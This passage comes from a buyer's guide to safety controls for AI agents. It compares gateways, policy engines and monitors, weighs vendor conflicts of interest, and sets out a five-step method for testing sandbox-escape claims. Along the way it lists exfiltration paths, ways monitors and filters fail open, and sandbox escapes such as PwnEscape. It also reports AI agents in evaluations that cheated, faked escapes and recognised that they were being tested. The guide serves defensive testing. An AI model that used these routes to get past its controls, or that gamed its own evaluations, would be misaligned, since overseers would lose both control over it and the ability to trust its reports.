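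AWS's guide to choosing thresholds gives no detection or false-alarm rates for its own filters. The closest figures are for Anthropic's Auto Mode, whose reviewing model caught 91.6% of attacks and flagged 9.7% of harmless runs in the Tether study.

These rates look better than they would feel in an office. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day, 10 of which contain an attack:

attacks caught: 10 × 0.916 ≈ 9

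false alarms: 9,990 × 0.097 ≈ 969

share of alarms that are real: 9 ÷ (9 + 969) ≈ 0.9%

If the reviewer blocks whatever it flags, it stops nine attacks and interrupts 969 legitimate jobs. If it only raises alerts, somebody has to check more than 100 to find one attack. With Tether's written policy in its instructions, the reviewer flagged 3.5% of harmless runs. That rate would cut the false alarms to about 350 but still leave roughly 40 alerts for each attack caught. A model-based filter makes more sense on a few risky actions, such as refunds above a certain amount, than on everything an agent does.

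Filters can also fail or respond too slowly. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that connects business software, offers an integration that checks messages between agents with Bedrock Guardrails. By default, it rejects a message if no verdict arrives within five seconds, but an operator can choose to let messages through instead. It also has a sampling rate, and below 100% the filter presumably checks only some of the messages.

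AWS's guide to LOG_ONLY mode doesn't explain what its gateway does if an active filter fails. AWS's *Errors* lists an error code for internal failures, which might mean the gateway blocks the call. But the sample filter is a forbid rule, and Cedar skips forbid rules that produce errors. If AWS treats a failed filter the same way, the call would go through whenever another rule permits it. Customers can find out by making the filter unavailable in a test account.

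### Dashboards and alerts

A company with hundreds of agents needs to know which ones it has and how they are configured. Microsoft's Foundry Control Plane lets a company manage and observe its agents centrally, and Agent 365 is another Microsoft product for overseeing them. Microsoft describes the toolkit as enforcing rules on each agent and Foundry as providing the management view. An administrator who sees an unwanted refund there can act against the agent, but the money has already gone. Before relying on a dashboard's "block" button, a buyer should find out whether it cancels the agent's credentials, stops its program or only removes it from a list of approved agents.

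Security firms sell checks on the configuration itself. Trend Micro's *Configure policy engine for AgentCore gateway* covers a check for AWS gateways that have no policy engine. It can reveal that there are no rules between an agent and the billing system. The check only looks at the gateway's settings, so it can't block a refund. If it only looks for an attached engine, it would pass a gateway that is in LOG_ONLY mode or whose single rule permits everything.

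### The products compared

| Product | Enforcement point | Default mode | Behaviour on failure | Uncovered paths | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Policy (AWS) | The gateway between the agent and its tools | Blocks; refuses calls that no rule permits | Cedar skips a rule that produces an error; session rules reject calls without a session ID; AWS's policy guides don't cover a failure of the whole engine | MCP prompts and resources; the shell, browser and other tools attached outside the gateway; direct internet access | AWS's policy guides name none |
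| Agent Governance Toolkit (Microsoft) | Inside the agent's process | Allows everything until somebody loads rules; strict mode refuses by default | Refuses the action if evaluating a rule causes an error | Code that changes the shared process; programs the agent has started; harmful sequences of permitted calls | Periculo's red-team analysis, which Microsoft credits with finding settings that leave agents without rules |
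| Bedrock Guardrails in AgentCore (AWS) | The same gateway, using a model's score | Blocks above the customer's threshold | AWS's guide to LOG_ONLY mode is silent on active filters; MuleSoft's separate link rejects messages by default | Everything the gateway misses; text that the rule doesn't pass to the filter; attacks with low scores | AWS's threshold guide names none; the Tether study tested a comparable reviewer, Auto Mode |
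| Configuration check (Trend Micro) | None; it examines the gateway's settings | Reports | Alerts stop and agents carry on | Every individual action; possibly gateways in LOG_ONLY mode | A buyer can detach an engine in a test account and see whether an alert arrives |
| Foundry Control Plane (Microsoft) | None before the action; Microsoft leaves that to the toolkit | Observes | Agents that don't depend on it carry on unobserved | Agents that nobody has connected to it; anything that happens before an administrator reacts | A buyer can start an unregistered agent and see whether it appears |

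## Weighing the seller's interests and the evaluator's independence

Most of the public evidence about these products comes from the companies that sell them. Nvidia wrote the documentation for OpenShell and Sentry, supplied the speed figures and made the claim about Hugging Face. A buyer has to decide how much to trust the seller's claims, and what an outside evaluator would need to produce better evidence.

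### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion, or about 93%, came from its data-centre business, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

The safety platform helps that business most directly through hardware sales. OpenShell is free, but Sentry, the layer that is supposed to keep working if an agent takes over the server, needs a BlueField-4 card from Nvidia. Customers who worry more about agents therefore have more reason to buy the card.

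Monitoring also uses computing power. Bomey quotes Brad Gastwirth of the firm Circular Technology, who points out that security agents running beside ordinary ones create "another inference workload" (inference is running a trained model). The size of that workload depends on the kind of check. A rule engine that compares a request with a list uses very little computing power. If a second model reads everything the agent does and uses a fifth as much computing power as the agent, the customer needs about 20% more. If selling computing power were its only concern, Nvidia would favour AI judges over fixed rules. Yet OpenShell, the part Nvidia gives away, works mainly by fixed rules, which counts slightly in the company's favour.

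Nvidia's biggest interest is probably in the pace of AI development, because labs that pause training need fewer chips. On 25 September, OpenAI said that it would pause training of its most capable models, and Nvidia launched its platform three days later. If Sentry brought in $1 billion a quarter from card sales, a figure invented for comparison, that would be less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. A slowdown that cut data-centre sales by 1% would cost Nvidia slightly more, about $1.08 billion. Nvidia therefore gains if people believe that agents are controllable, even if it never sells a card for the purpose.

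Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, publicly argued for that belief. The Straits Times reports that Huang treated safety as an engineering challenge and saw no need for more regulation or global coordination. Huang also joined President Trump in rejecting warnings from some AI developers that the technology could lead to human extinction, but insisted on rigorous safety testing. Huang has since resigned, and Colette Kress, the finance chief, is running the company for now (Revell, *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO*, 12 November 2026). Any successor will have much the same financial reasons to oppose a slowdown.

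Nvidia also has a stake in its best example, the breach at Hugging Face. When Boitano said the platform "could have stopped the breach", Nvidia had already agreed, earlier in September, to buy Hugging Face for about $13 billion. Hugging Face holds many of the records that could support or undermine that claim, including its log of the agents' actions. OpenAI has its own records and no obvious reason to favor Nvidia, so outsiders would not have to rely entirely on Nvidia's account.

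The September launch was the second time Nvidia drew a lesson from this break-in. In July, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argued that the incident showed why defenders need open models, which anyone can download and run. Closed AI tools had blocked Hugging Face's forensic work, so its investigators used the open model GLM 5.2. Both lessons may be right, but they also suit Nvidia's business, because it publishes open models and sells the chips that run them.

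### The alliance and its incident exchange

Nvidia drew the July lesson when it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that shares open security tools for AI. In the same announcement, Nvidia asked policymakers not to impose "blanket restrictions" on the most advanced open systems. The alliance started with roughly two dozen members on 27 July and had more than 120 a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined.

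On 4 August, alliance members proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Companies would report incidents and near misses to the exchange in confidence. It would warn those affected, look for controls that keep failing and publish recommendations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft includes time limits, such as 72 hours for notifying customers. In early September, the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

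The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Pilots can report mistakes to NASA because it neither regulates airlines nor sells them aircraft. The companies that drafted the proposal, however, sell the products whose failures SAFE would study. The proposal acknowledges this conflict of interest and recommends that no single vendor control the findings.

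The drafting companies named in the proposal are Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat. All four of the others have business ties to Nvidia:

- Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face.
- Cisco has built a product called DefenseClaw that runs on top of OpenShell, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.
- CrowdStrike is adapting one of Nvidia's models for security work.
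- Red Hat is integrating OpenShell into its own software, as Nvidia (2026) announced in June.

Ties like these are common in the industry and don't show that anyone shaped the draft to suit Nvidia, but they do mean that the five names on the document don't represent five independent opinions. The more than 100 organisations working with the safety platform aren't independent judges of it either, since companies that build on OpenShell have little reason to publicise its weaknesses.

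By early September, the alliance had moved to the Linux Foundation. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, welcomed the move after calling it "a little troubling" for one company to direct such a group. A neutral host makes it harder for Nvidia to suppress a finding. Amazon and Microsoft are also members, and because they sell competing controls, they have a commercial reason to object if SAFE favours OpenShell.

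Confidentiality will probably bring in more reports, because a company that fears bad publicity might otherwise stay silent. But if SAFE publishes only general advice, a buyer may not learn how often a particular product failed. Publishing a finding about a failure of OpenShell, by name, would be an early sign of SAFE's independence.

### The case for trusting Nvidia

OpenShell's code is open, so outsiders can check many of Nvidia's claims about it. A programmer can read the code, rather than rely on the manual, to see what happens when an operator leaves out the `enforcement` line. OpenShell also runs on Intel and Arm chips, and Nvidia's *OpenShell* page offers customers a choice of models, agents and harnesses. If Nvidia neglected the software or made it favour its own hardware, other companies could maintain their own version of the code. This is a strong reply for OpenShell, provided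 that people with the right skills read the code, but it doesn't help much with Sentry, whose most important protections depend on Nvidia's card.

Nvidia can also argue that some controls have to come from a chip maker. A software company can't add a protected signing key to a finished chip, and it would need the manufacturer's cooperation to read a server's memory from a separate card. That is a good reason for Nvidia to build such a monitor, although Marvell's DPU shows that other chip makers can build controls too. But it doesn't justify leaving the testing to Nvidia alone.

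Nvidia also has more to lose from a false claim than a small start-up would, because a public failure of its safety platform could damage its reputation and cost it sales worth far more than the platform. Nvidia disclosed critical flaws in its August security bulletin, only a month before the launch, which is consistent with this argument.

However, a failure hurts Nvidia's reputation only if people discover it and trace it to the product. If the sales agent leaks figures through a series of currency lookups, nobody may ever notice. If an operator has left a rule in audit mode, Nvidia can fairly point to its documentation. Reputation is an even weaker check on the Hugging Face claim, because nobody can rerun last July's attack as it happened. Unless somebody rebuilds the attack in a replica, Nvidia risks little by saying what its platform "could have" done. Its promise of quarantine in milliseconds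 is riskier, because any customer with the hardware can time it.

A buyer who avoided Nvidia would still face conflicts of interest. AWS also earns money when customers use more computing, and Trend Micro's criticism of OpenShell ended with advice to buy another layer of security.

### How much a seller's word is worth

Sellers would praise their products whether they were good or bad, so their praise is weak evidence of quality, though a conflict of interest does not make a claim false.

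An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose that 50 of 100 products are sound, meaning that an agent can't escape them. All 50 sellers of sound products claim that an agent can't escape, and so do 40 of the 50 sellers of unsound ones, some of them sincerely. Suppose also that an independent test passes 90% of sound products and 10% of unsound ones. In the last row of the table, the seller commissions five such tests and publishes only the best result.

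| What the buyer sees | Sound products with this evidence | Unsound products with this evidence | Chance that the product is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's claim | 50 | 40 | 50 ÷ 90 ≈ 56% |
| A pass in one independent test | 45 | 5 | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% |
| A pass in the best of five tests | About 50 | About 20 | 50 ÷ 70 ≈ 71% |

The seller's claim barely improves on a coin toss. A single independent test helps a great deal, and it helps equally whether the seller is honest or not. The last row is worse than the second even though the seller paid for four more tests, because an unsound product has five chances to pass:

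1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If the seller had to publish all five results, the buyer would be much better off than with one. Under the same assumptions, 99% of sound products would pass at least three of the tests, and fewer than 1% of unsound ones would. Tests of the same product tend to miss the same problems, so both effects would be smaller in practice. Still, a seller who controls publication can undo much of the benefit of hiring an outside evaluator.

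Some of the extra evidence is easy to get. A customer can check in an afternoon whether OpenShell blocks a DELETE request, and then Nvidia's motives no longer matter to that question. Nvidia's motives matter most for claims that few customers can check themselves, such as the promise that an agent cannot bypass the controls.

### Who pays the checker

Even an outside checker may shade the results if the company being checked pays for the work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7% of plants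 broke the limit, when 59% actually did.

Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, the control group, kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other engineers recheck a random selection of the readings. In the second year, they also tied these auditors' pay to accuracy.

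Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Duflo and colleagues report that the plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group. (A standard deviation measures how much the plants' emissions vary.) The average fall was modest and came mostly from the plants that had polluted most.

Because the plants were assigned to the two groups by lottery, the changes very likely caused the improvement. The experiment can't show which change contributed most. Central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the plant, but the rechecks gave them a reason to be careful whoever paid them. A buyer who copies only the central fund may get a smaller improvement.

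Two engineers who sample smoke from the same chimney should get similar readings, but two teams that try to break out of an agent platform's sandbox may get different results because one is more skilled. If the first team publishes its method and settings, another team can still check its results by repeating the same attempts. Vendors or large customers could pay into a central fund, and an organisation with nothing to sell could assign the testers. SAFE's host could conceivably run such a fund, though its draft doesn't propose one.

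### When vendors leave the test

An evaluator's independence is of little use if vendors can decline to be tested. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs well-known voluntary evaluations that imitate real attackers' methods and record what each security product detects. According to Techzine, the number of participating vendors fell from 30 in 2022 to 29, then 19, and then 11 in 2025.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew from the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations in 2025 and gave similar reasons. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that withdrawal would let Microsoft focus its resources on its own security programme and new products. SentinelOne also wanted to concentrate on product and engineering work. Palo Alto Networks said it was refocusing its engineering and testing resources, and mentioned that its product had detected 100%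 of the attack techniques in the previous two evaluations.

These reasons are plausible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* reports that Charles Clancy of MITRE, who was in close contact with the three companies, agreed that taking part takes a lot of resources. But a company that expected a bad result could give the same explanation, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. A company with two perfect scores also has little to gain from a third test and could lose its perfect record.

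A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that vendors who advertise 100% scores are probably showing selected results, using settings that would be unrealistic in a real company, or treating the exercise as a contest. Unrealistic settings could also skew tests of agent platforms. A tester could get an excellent result by putting every OpenShell rule in enforce mode, but that result would be of little use to a customer with half its rules in audit mode.

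Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* nevertheless defends outside evaluations, because buyers can't always see how security products work. CrowdStrike and Trend Micro stayed in the 2025 round, so large vendors can evidently find the resources. If enough buyers made participation a condition of purchase, vendors would expect to lose more by staying away than by taking part.

### The evaluator's terms

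Evaluators who call themselves independent can work under very different contracts. Before relying on a report about an agent platform, a buyer should find out what the evaluator agreed to.

- Who chose the tests? A vendor that picks them can leave out the path it worries about, such as a script that opens its own connection.
- What could the evaluator reach? Somebody without a BlueField-4 can test OpenShell but not Sentry. If Nvidia lends the card, it also decides who gets to test. Access to source code and internal logs helps an evaluator find weaknesses that attempts from outside would miss.
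- Who paid, and could the result affect later work? A fixed fee paid in advance is better than one that depends on the vendor's approval. Even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to criticise a company that can end its access.
- Who decided whether to publish? If the vendor can veto a report, the reports that appear are the flattering ones, as in the best-of-five example.
- What could the vendor remove? It has good reason to keep a working attack secret until customers have updated. It has no such reason to hide how many attacks succeeded.
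- How long could the vendor hold the report back? Security researchers often give companies about 90 days to fix a flaw. OpenShell's file protections changed substantially between June and November, so a report that appears six months late may describe software that no longer exists.

Two AI labs have put terms like these into practice. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

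| Term | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish | Four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently |
| The company's powers over a report | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

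On paper, METR has the stronger position at Anthropic. Someone with an employee's access can follow a lead that nobody anticipated, while an agreed scope may exclude it. "Confidential information" could also cover more than a "narrow" redaction. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage of using four organisations with different methods, which are less likely to all miss the same thing and would be harder for a company to pressure.

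How a company uses its powers matters as much as how they are worded. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the estimate on METR's word. But METR was able to disclose the extent of the redactions, and it also said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration. Being free to do both makes an evaluator much more valuable.

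Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside a bank. But bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank can't end their access when it dislikes their findings, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's agreement. METR also appears on both companies' lists, so much of the outside scrutiny now depends on one small organisation staying on good terms with both.

Both arrangements concern AI labs, but a buyer could ask Nvidia for similar terms for its platform. A single office customer has little bargaining power. Large companies that have adopted OpenShell, such as IBM and Databricks, have more, and they could ask as a group for an evaluator with access to Sentry's code and an unconditional right to publish its success and failure counts.

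### What the licences allow

An evaluator with no contract still has to obey the software's licence, and some licences restrict what users may publish. Oracle added such a term to its database licence after the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering speed tests in the early 1980s, and people still call these terms DeWitt clauses. Security software has had them too. In 2003, a New York court ordered Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, to stop telling customers they needed its consent to publish reviews.

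OpenShell is open source, and the standard definition of open source rules out licences that restrict what people may use the software for. Anyone can therefore attack a copy of OpenShell on their own machines and publish the results, good or bad. Testers should still keep the licence file that came with the version they tested, because products that combine OpenShell with other software may add their own terms.

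The position is less clear for Sentry. Nvidia's catalogue entry for *DOCA Argus*, the component that reads the server's memory, places it under a separate contract, the NVIDIA Networking Product Agreement. Anybody who downloads and uses Argus accepts that agreement, but the entry doesn't spell out its terms, so it doesn't settle whether a user may publish test results. The Straits Times describes both parts of Nvidia's platform as open-source tools, which is a poor description of Sentry as a whole if one of its main components carries a contract like this.

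DOCA is a collection of tools and services, and a licence for one doesn't necessarily apply to the rest. Before downloading anything, a tester should ask Nvidia which agreement covers Tower, Argus, the AI classifiers and the card's firmware, and search each agreement for the words "benchmark", "publish", "disclose" and "reverse engineer". Reverse engineering matters because a tester may need to take software apart to find out why a check failed. If a clause is restrictive or unclear, the tester should ask for written permission before the purchase, while Nvidia still wants the sale.

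A test may also be subject to other companies' terms. A tester who uses Claude or GPT as the agent that tries to escape may need the model provider's permission for hacking work, and one who rents the server may need the cloud company's permission. If any company refuses, the published report should name the missing test and give the reason, so that readers don't assume the attack was tried and failed.

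## Designing tests of the claims

A tester can check a seller's claims in five steps: write the claim down, try every path it covers, break the controls, attack them, and measure how much they hinder ordinary work. This order saves effort because the earlier steps can reveal simple problems, such as a rule in audit mode, before anyone hires skilled attackers. Writing the claim down first also keeps the seller from saying, after a week of attacks, that the claim never covered them. The examples below use OpenShell and the sales agent, but the same steps work for a gateway such as AWS's or a library such as Microsoft's.

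### Step 1: Write a claim that can fail

The claim that an agent "cannot bypass" the controls is almost impossible to disprove. If an agent gets out, the seller can answer that the customer chose the wrong settings or that the product was never meant to cover that route. Nvidia has a good rule against this. It says that security claims should state the exact paths they cover, the assumptions behind them and whatever they leave out. A tester can hold Nvidia to that rule by filling in a form before the test:

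| Part of the claim | Example for the sales agent |
|---|---|
| Product | OpenShell on Docker, with the exact version of OpenShell and of the Linux kernel |
| Settings | The company's own policy file, with `enforcement: enforce` on every inspected host and `hard_requirement` for files |
| Covered actions | Sending any part of the sales table to a host that the policy doesn't list; deleting anything on the report server |
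| Attacker | An agent that can run any code under its ordinary account, with 48 hours per attempt and no help from staff |
| Exclusions | Messages hidden in permitted requests; timing channels; requests that an employee has approved |

The claim is then that no covered action takes effect, whatever this attacker does.

The settings need the most care because similar-looking entries in a policy file can give very different protection. Nvidia's security guide explains that a host marked `tls: skip` receives encrypted traffic that the proxy has not read, and that `access: full` permits every request the proxy inspects. A tester who tries only one ordinary web host learns nothing about either setting. The exclusions also need checking, since a seller can make a claim worthless by excluding everything a buyer worries about.

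To check the wording, the tester describes ten imaginary events to two people who haven't discussed the claim. In one event, the agent emails the table to a colleague whose mailbox forwards everything to a private account. The claim passes only if the two people agree on whether each event would break it and the seller commits to a wording. The tester then publishes the form or leaves a dated copy with somebody else, so that nobody can narrow the claim later.

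### Step 2: Try every path

Nvidia tells designers to control eight kinds of effect: files, processes, network requests, API calls, data operations, the allocation of computing resources, communication and devices. The tester can use these as a checklist, listing under each heading the ways this particular agent could cause the effect. For example, the sales table could leave through the upload tool, a Python script, an email attachment, a second agent, or a shared folder that another program copies to the cloud. A scheduled job could also send it after the agent's session has ended. To find less obvious paths, the tester checks where every network connection, attached folder and credential in the sandbox leads.

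The tester then attempts one harmless forbidden action on each path. For these attempts, the tester replaces the real sales table with an invented one containing a different random number each time, so the number in any copy that gets out shows which path it took. The tester controls all the destinations, including a server that stands in for the file-sharing site, a test mailbox and a copy of the report database. These destinations provide the independent record.

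A fixed script should make these attempts from the same environment and account as the agent's code. If the tester instead asks the model to upload the table, the model may refuse or choose another route, and the result will reflect the model's behavior more than the platform's. Each attempt also needs a trial run with the controls off. An upload that fails because of a mistyped address would otherwise look like a successful block.

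| Did the action take effect at the destination? | Platform's log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | A denial | Blocked |
| No | Nothing | Unclear; something else may have stopped the action, or the log may be incomplete |
| Yes | An entry for the action | Logged only |
| Yes | Nothing | Unseen |
| Yes | A denial | Enforcement failed, and the log is wrong |

For an enforcement claim, a path fails if the forbidden action takes effect even once. For a recording claim, every attempt has to appear in the log with the right program, destination and time. A platform can pass one test and fail the other. An average score is misleading because a platform that blocks 19 of 20 paths scores 95% but still leaves the agent a way through. This strict standard is consistent with Nvidia's own view that any path around the controls is an "architectural defect".

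The same equipment can time a quarantine. The script breaks a rule and then sends the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the tester's server, one every millisecond, over a connection that the policy permits. If the last number to arrive is 340, the agent stayed connected for about a third of a second after the violation, including the time the monitor took to notice it. The quarantine passes if this delay is within the limit on the form.

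### Step 3: Break the controls

Next the tester stops, overloads or misconfigures one component at a time on a test copy of the system and repeats the attempts from step 2. Nvidia's rule is that a missing or out-of-date control should put the system into a safer, pre-approved state, so the form should name that state for each component.

| Fault | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the supervisor, which runs OpenShell's proxy | The agent loses all its connections | The agent can connect directly |
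| Replace the file of a permitted program | OpenShell refuses the program's connections | The replacement connects |
| Use a Linux kernel without the Landlock features that OpenShell needs | The sandbox doesn't start | The agent runs without the file limits |
| Add a folder rule that OpenShell can't apply, with `hard_requirement` set | The sandbox doesn't start | The agent runs and can open the folder |
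| Use a Kubernetes network plugin that ignores network policies | Another barrier still stops a direct connection | A direct connection succeeds |
| Fill the disk that holds the log | The agent stops, or the log continues elsewhere | The agent carries on without a record |
| Restart the DPU while the agent is working | The server's traffic waits until the monitor is back | Traffic flows past unmonitored |

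According to Nvidia's guide, OpenShell should pass the tests with the replaced program, the old kernel and the folder rule. These tests are still worth running, because the guide describes what the developers intended and each test takes only minutes.

To overload a component, the tester sends it thousands of harmless requests with a few forbidden ones among them. A proxy that falls behind might let some requests through unchecked, and a log might drop entries.

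It matters a great deal whether the agent could cause the fault itself. Only an administrator can swap the Kubernetes plugin, so the remedy is to restrict the administrators. But an agent may well be able to fill a disk or start enough programs to overwhelm a monitor. If a control then fails open, the agent can bypass it, and the result is as serious as an arrival in step 2.

The tester should repeat the attempts after the component recovers, because it may resume with an older policy or leave open a connection that the agent made during the outage.

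### Step 4: Attack the platform with people and current models

The first three steps cover only the paths that somebody thought of. To find others, the tester needs skilled people and the strongest available agents working in a range, which is a simulated network built for practising attacks. What they find depends heavily on their skill, and AI attackers are improving fast.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had its security reviewed and planted no way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it was one of the models that had broken into Hugging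 Face in July. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, found a smaller but still large difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, successful runs | None | 11 of 12 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
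| FrontierCyber, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, "elite" challenges | 0% | 0% |

Sol did not break Zero Energy in any run, but both of Sol's successors did. A seller whose sandbox has withstood Sol should expect buyers to ask about the successors too.

The institute tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a network, which is a different task from leaving a sandbox, so the result doesn't show that the model could escape from OpenShell. It also doesn't show how the model would do against a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. But a tester wants an attacker at full strength, so switching off the safeguards makes the result more relevant to this step. According to Thesis9, the quickest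 run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, so a tester can afford many attempts.

The attacker's strength also dates quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's estimate, made in February, of how long a hacking task models could complete with 80% reliability. That length was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a year, the growth is

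2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

or almost sixfold, and newer models have since beaten the projection. Models that anyone can download were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, as the AI Security Institute found, though it warned that they may not repeat the latest jumps as quickly. A test report should therefore name the attacking model and its date, and the tester should repeat this step when a clearly stronger model appears. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

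A strong model can still make a weak attacker if the test is badly set up. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists several lessons from its own testing that apply here:

- Agents achieve more when they have more computing power. The tester should state the budget and keep raising it until extra attempts stop producing anything new.
- The institute found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. An agent may report an escape that never happened, or exploit a mistake in the range instead of the product. Somebody has to read what it did and confirm each escape at the destination.
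- Agents can learn a lot about where they are. In April, the open-source agent OpenClaw worked out the institute's name from inside a sandbox and inferred who one of its operators was. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently, so the tester should tell it outright to escape and not wait to see whether it tries.
- Test agents can do real damage, as they did in the institute's own incident this summer.

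Because of that last danger, the range can't rely on the platform under test to contain the attackers. It needs an outer barrier that works differently, such as a physically separate network, and it should hold only invented data and worthless credentials. For this kind of work, Nvidia recommends blocking communications by default, automatic quarantine and the strongest available isolation. One named person should be authorized to switch everything off without asking anyone.

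The tester also needs to know whether an attack failed because the product is secure or because the attack was poor. One way to find out is to plant weaknesses in some copies of the system and see whether the attackers find them. For instance, the tester could install a version of OpenShell from before the August patches. The platform passes if the attackers find most of the planted weaknesses but cannot disprove the claim on the real version. It fails if anyone disproves the claim on the real version in a way that a second person can reproduce. If the attackers find nothing, not even the planted weaknesses, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs better attackers.

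### Vercel's million-dollar challenge

In August Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, invited the public to attempt this kind of attack on a live product. Its customers use Vercel Sandbox to run code written by agents. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and a filter outside the machine checks the connections it makes. Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total for breaking out, and its rules answer most of the questions on the form in step 1:

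- The challenge ran from 18 August to 1 September on HackerOne, a site where companies pay for reports of security flaws.
- Researchers could try to reach the host computer, interfere with another customer's sandbox or get past the network filter. Vercel excluded escapes that only led from the inner container to the surrounding virtual machine, because it treats the virtual machine as the boundary.
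- Vercel assumed that the code in the sandbox was completely hostile and had full control of the virtual machine.
- Payments depended on severity, from $1,000 to $5,000 for a minor flaw up to between $25,000 and $50,000 for a critical one. The money would have covered 20 reports at the highest rate.
- Researchers had to demonstrate the flaw on a running sandbox. Vercel paid nothing for flaws that somebody had only spotted by analysing code.

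Vercel also promised to publish the techniques and fixes, and it published a summary. Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that the final tally contained only one critical finding, from Yibelo's own team at the security firm pwn.ai. The flaw was in the host computers' Linux kernel, not in anything Vercel had built.

The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a research team read small pieces of the host's memory on Vercel's live sandboxes. The team also crashed a host and took full control of one, but only on its own machines, which it had set up to match Vercel's. According to Vercel, none of the researchers demonstrated access to customers' data. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10.

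A careful company can therefore have a critical hole in its sandbox without having made a mistake. The pwn.ai team found nothing wrong with Vercel's settings and considered the product better protected than the industry norm. Almost every large cloud separates its customers with the same layer of Linux, and OpenShell's limits on files and system calls are also Linux kernel features, so the form in step 1 includes the kernel version. Two safety products from different companies can fail together if they run on the same kernel.

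The challenge also supports combining people with models. Before it began, Vercel's technology chief had used an open model with no safeguards to attack the sandbox. The model explored the kernel and built its own tools but didn't get out. The pwn.ai team found the flaw within three days using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that later failed every run on Zero Energy. People directed the work, questioned the model's findings and checked them on real systems. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a tester who had used Sol on its own might have concluded that the sandbox was safe.

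The challenge has some weaknesses as a model for other sellers. Vercel decided how severe each finding was, and a scheme that pays only for successes doesn't measure the effort behind failed attempts. Testing is also worth continuing after a challenge ends. Six weeks after this one closed, a start-up called AIR published a flaw in the same product's network filter that could let an agent send data to places its operator had not approved. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) quotes AIR's co-founder as saying that even a standard hardened sandbox has flaws of this kind.

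Nvidia could run a similar challenge for Sentry by giving researchers remote access to servers that have it installed.

### Step 5: Measure the cost to ordinary work

A platform that blocks everything will pass the enforcement tests in steps 2 to 4. In the last step, the agent therefore does a set of ordinary tasks with and without the platform, using the same model, harness and instructions. The platform must keep the same settings as in the earlier steps. Otherwise a seller could use strict rules to pass the enforcement tests and loose ones to pass this step.

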